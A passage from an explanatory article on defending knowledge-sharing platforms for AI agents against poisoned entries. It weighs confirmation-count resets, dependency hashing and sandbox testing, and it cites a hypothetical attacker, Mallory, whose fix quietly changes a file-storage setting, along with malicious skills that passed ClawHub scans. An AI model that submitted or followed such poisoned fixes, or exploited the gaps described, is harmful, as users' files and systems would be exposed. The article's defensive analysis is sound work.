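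The rule might discourage honest authors from improving entries, though, since even correcting a spelling mistake would reset the count. A platform could let a reviewer other than the author carry confirmations over after a trivial edit. For code, it would be safer to reset the count after every edit, since Mallory needs to change only one setting.

The hash would also have to cover more than the visible text. If a fix installs a package, the confirmation should record the exact version, and if it downloads a file, the platform should record a hash of that file. Otherwise, the prankster with the holiday photographs could still change the list of camera names without losing any confirmations. Some fixes depend on an online service, and a hash of the entry can't detect changes the owner makes to that service.

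### Running the fix in a sandbox

Another suggestion on Hacker News was to test each claim in a container, an isolated environment where code can run without touching anyone's real files. An agent would create dummy data, try the fix, and publish the test and its result. Unlike a confirmation, this would show that the code had run, if the platform did the testing itself. The test could also record what else the code did, such as contacting an unexpected server.

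One commenter claimed that testing an entry would use 1,000 times as many resources as submitting a bad one, so an adversary could overwhelm the platform. Another doubted the figure, and neither gave any measurements. If a test costs 10 cents and 500 agents later use the entry, testing costs only a fiftieth of a cent per use. But an adversary who submitted 50,000 worthless entries would cost the platform $5,000, so the platform would need to limit how many tests each owner could request.

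The available evidence for sandbox testing is indirect. Freund caught the XZ Utils backdoor by running the software, but ClawHub's automatic scans passed malicious skills. Neither the announcement of Stack Overflow for Agents nor cq's design documents report a trial of sandbox testing for answers. Sandbox testing would miss faults that appear only on particular hardware or with a company's own data.

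A sandbox also detects only the problems its tests check for. A simple test of Mallory's fix would upload a dummy file, confirm that it arrived and pass the entry. To catch the second setting, the test would also have to try to open the file as a stranger. A security expert could write that check once, and the platform could then run it on every entry about file storage.
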